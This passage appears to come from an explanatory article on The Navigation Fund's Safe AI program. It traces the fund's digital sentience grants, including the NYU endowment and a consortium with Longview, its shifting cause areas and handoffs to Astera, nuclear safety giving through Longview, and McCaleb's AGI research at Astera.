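| Karthik Ram | Program officer, open science | Tax return for 2024; program since closed |

Marks and St Louis are therefore the only program officers with good evidence that they were still in their posts in 2026. Keith may well have still been in hers, since her program was running that February.

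## The Safe AI program and the changes of 2025 and 2026

Safe AI was the first cause area listed on the fund's website in 2023, but also the least developed. The fund described its other four areas in the present tense, writing for example that it invested in neglected work on climate change. On AI, according to the text Vincent Weisser copied into *The Navigation Fund launched + is hiring a program officer*, it wrote only that it would "explore opportunities to promote altruistic and beneficial outcomes". It named no particular danger from AI and didn't say whether it would pay for technical research, policy work or something else.

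### The Safe AI post

A program officer was supposed to turn this into a strategy, but no public source names anyone who took the job or ran the fund's AI grants under another title.

The fund's tax return for 2024 makes an early appointment to the Safe AI post unlikely. Grantable lists program officers for criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and open science, and the lowest-paid of them, Jesse Marks, received $157,545. Anyone who started in the Safe AI post before mid-March 2024 at the advertised $200,000 salary would have earned more than Marks that year, and the fund would have had to list them among its best-paid employees. The return might not show someone who started later or worked as a contractor.

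### The $20 million

The $20 million a year in Weisser's headline was almost certainly the target for all cause areas together. The passages he quoted from the fund's website contain no budget, but the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the fund describes the figure this way. The entry is weak evidence by itself, because Weisser's post is one of its two references, though the fund's spending also supports this reading.

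According to Cause IQ, the fund described about $4 million in grants in 2023, none of them for AI. In 2024 it granted $35.1 million. By Impala's figures, a little under half of that went to the Humane America Animal Foundation. Another $20 million for AI would have used up nearly everything left for criminal justice, climate and open science.

The fund may still have made AI safety grants that don't appear in its tax returns, because it sent about $17 million to Vanguard Charitable and the final recipients of that money are not public. The 2023 grant to Vanguard was for criminal justice reform, so at least part of the total was not for AI.

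In early 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, wrote that he had heard new donors were starting to make larger grants in AI safety. He gave the fund as an example but named no recipient or amount (80,000 Hours, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, 2025).

### Grants on whether AI systems can suffer

The AI grants with a clear public record are for work on digital sentience, the possibility that an AI system could have experiences such as pleasure or pain. Researchers in this field ask whether people could harm an AI, while AI safety researchers try to stop AI from harming people, for instance by testing whether a model deceives its operators or would help someone build a weapon.

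The largest of these grants went to New York University. In May 2024 the fund gave $5 million toward a $6 million endowment for the university's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, and Polaris Ventures gave the rest, according to *Announcing a $6,000,000 endowment for NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy*. The center grew out of a program that started in 2022. It studies the consciousness and the moral, legal and political status of animals and AI systems. The philosopher Jeff Sebo heads the center and also directs the university's Center for Environmental and Animal Protection, according to Daily Nous' *NYU Receives $6 Million for Mind, Ethics, & Policy Center* (2024).

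An endowment is a long commitment because the university invests the money and spends the returns. At a typical payout of 4 to 5 percent, $6 million provides about $240,000 to $300,000 a year indefinitely. The fund's share was about a seventh of everything it granted in 2024.

There is no public account of who chose the center. Marks had just started that month, and the fund had no known AI officer. Coman-Hidy and Andrea Gunn probably handled the grant, with the board's approval. The subject was close to their earlier work, since farm animals and AI systems both raise the question of how to treat beings whose capacity to suffer is disputed.

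The fund's next known AI project was the Digital Sentience Consortium, a joint call for applications with the funder Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and makes grants for them. Zach Freitas-Groff of Longview announced it on May 28, 2025, in *Digital sentience funding opportunities*. *Digital minds in 2025*, a review of the field, describes the call as the first large-scale one specifically for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status.

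The consortium offered research fellowships, fellowships for people changing careers, and grants for applied projects, all with a deadline of July 9. A research fellow at a university could receive a salary of $55,000 to $100,000, plus 10% of that for research costs, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. Suggested topics included whether AI models can report reliably on their own internal states, and which features of a computer system might be associated with good or bad experiences.

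Freitas-Groff estimated that only a few dozen people worked on these questions full-time. He planned to back a variety of approaches and see which worked. He also acknowledged that he is an economist with no background in philosophy or computer science.

Longview seems to have made most of the decisions. It hosted the consortium and answered applicants' questions, and fellows had to live in countries where it could make grants. But Longview Philanthropy's *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience* left requests for extra resources to the "donors' discretion", so the funders kept some control. None of the three published how much it contributed or how they divided the decisions.

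AI safety work can conflict with concern for digital sentience. Developers restrict, retrain and shut down models partly to keep them under control, and some of these measures might be wrong if the models could suffer. Longview Philanthropy warned in its *Request for Proposals* for a second round, which closed in July 2026, against letting sympathy for AI get in the way of reducing risks and against ignoring future evidence about what models experience. In both rounds, Longview looked for applicants who understood how digital sentience relates to the risk of an AI catastrophe.

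Some projects could serve both purposes. The 2025 request for proposals covered efforts to get AI companies to build models that consider the interests of sentient beings, which would include people. But a grant to find out whether a model has feelings does little to stop it from causing harm, and these grants are not evidence that the fund ever had a working Safe AI program.

### When the cause areas changed

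By July 2025 digital sentience had taken the place of Safe AI in the list of focus areas that Research Connect published with the fund's call for open science projects using AI. Farm animal welfare, criminal justice and climate change have been on every known list since the launch. The other areas came and went:

| Date of list | Areas besides farm animals, criminal justice and climate |
|---|---|
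| November 2023 | Safe AI, open science |
| July 2025 | Digital sentience, open science |
| November 2025 | Open science |
| February 2026 | None |
| May 2026 | Nuclear safety, through Longview |

The last list comes from Granted AI's *Navigation Fund*, a grants directory entry that reproduces the fund's grants page. The directory labels the opportunity "AI Safety and Governance" and describes it as being for technical safety research and policy. The text copied from the fund doesn't mention AI, so the label is probably a mistake and isn't good evidence that the fund is inviting AI safety groups to apply.

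The fund therefore dropped the name Safe AI before mid-July 2025. By November, its home page no longer listed digital sentience. By January 31, 2026, Longview had added a note that the fund had "transferred this work to the Astera Institute to continue its development". Open science moved to Astera too.

The fund has not publicly explained either move. A division of labor between the two organizations would explain both, though this is an inference from where the programs went. Astera already employed scientists and was interested in AI and open research, while the fund kept the causes furthest from Astera's work. Seemay Chou was well placed to arrange this, as chair of the fund and president of Astera's foundation. The lack of an AI specialist might have been a reason to hand over digital sentience, but it doesn't explain the transfer of open science, which had an experienced program officer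 in Karthik Ram.

The fund continued to endorse the principle of open science after it closed the program. In May 2026, it stated on its grants page that research paid for by philanthropy belongs to the public and that researchers should share it promptly, without a paywall.

The fund's support for work on AI and society did not end all at once. The NYU endowment remains in place whatever the fund does next, and Longview still offered its 2026 fellows a place at the center's yearly summit. But Longview did not name The Navigation Fund as a partner in that round, which typically offered grants of $50,000 to $2 million.

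### Nuclear safety through Longview

Nuclear safety is the latest subject the fund is known to have added. The fund does this work through a partnership with Longview and has no known program officer for it.

A funder with its own program needs someone who knows the field, can find promising groups and can judge proposals. It also needs staff to check each organization and follow up on grants. Longview can do nearly all of this for a donor. Its specialists recommend grants and, once the donor approves them, check how the recipient governs itself, whether it has registered with the authorities and whether it expects major changes. The donor can then pay the recipient directly or through a donor-advised fund, or Longview can pay from one of its own funds. Longview's staff also follow up on the grant.

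The fund still has to choose the partner, decide how much to spend and judge the results. Coman-Hidy or Gunn could do that alongside their other work. They would not need to match the expertise of Carl Robichaud, who directs Longview's program on nuclear weapons policy.

Giving through a consortium can save a program officer a lot of work. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, whose calls for proposals appear in Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, received nearly 500 applications in its first round, found more than $68 million worth of promising proposals and awarded $5.4 million. One program officer would have struggled to read all of those applications, let alone investigate them. It is not public whether any of The Navigation Fund's money goes through this consortium, or how much the fund spends on nuclear safety.

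The main drawback is that the fund depends on Longview's judgment. Longview's staff decide which groups the donor hears about, and they gain the contacts and experience that would help the fund run its own program later. A partnership also makes it harder for outsiders to tell who chose a grant.

The arrangement fits the fund's view of applications. According to its grants page, the fund normally invites applicants because an open call could waste hundreds or thousands of hours for groups it can't support. The digital sentience call, which Longview hosted, was an exception. By February 2026 the fund was also offering to act as the partner itself, advertising regranting, advice and pooled funds to other philanthropists on its home page.

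### McCaleb's AI research at Astera

McCaleb's largest commitment to AI is Astera's own research project, which has a budget of over $1 billion for ten years. In February 2026, McCaleb announced that Dileep George, a researcher from Google DeepMind, would lead the work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks as well as people. Doris Tsao is chief scientist of the neuroscience division, for which Forbes reported a further $600 million in the article on QOSHE.

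The first commitment alone averages at least $100 million a year, more than the about $60 million that The Navigation Fund grants across all its programs.

Tsao's group studies how the brain produces perception and thought. Its researchers plan to record the brain activity of mice during simple tasks, such as finding their way through a maze, and to match patterns of activity to what each animal sees and does. George's group would use the findings to design new AI systems, and the failures of those systems could suggest new experiments. He hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026.

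McCaleb presents this partly as safety work. He argues that nobody can reliably explain why current models make the decisions they do, or keep their goals in line with human values when circumstances change. He thinks people would have a better chance of understanding a system that worked more like a brain.

That is plausible, but it depends on how well scientists come to understand the brain, a problem Tsao's group has yet to solve. A brain-like system could also have some of the motives that make people dangerous. If the project succeeds, it will create another route to powerful AI, which others could follow because Astera plans to publish its research. McCaleb sees that openness as an advantage because he believes progress on AGI is better spread across the field than kept private.

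The project could not simply replace a Safe AI grants program, because a program officer could have funded outside critics, policy groups or tests of any company's models, whereas George's team builds its own systems. Astera does support some more conventional safety research. Its website features Steve Byrnes, a physicist who studies AGI safety, mostly by thinking about neuroscience.

Neither McCaleb's announcement nor the Forbes article mentions The Navigation Fund. The fund had dropped the Safe AI name at least seven months before the announcement. McCaleb may have been planning the project by then, but no known source connects the billion dollars to the end of Safe AI.
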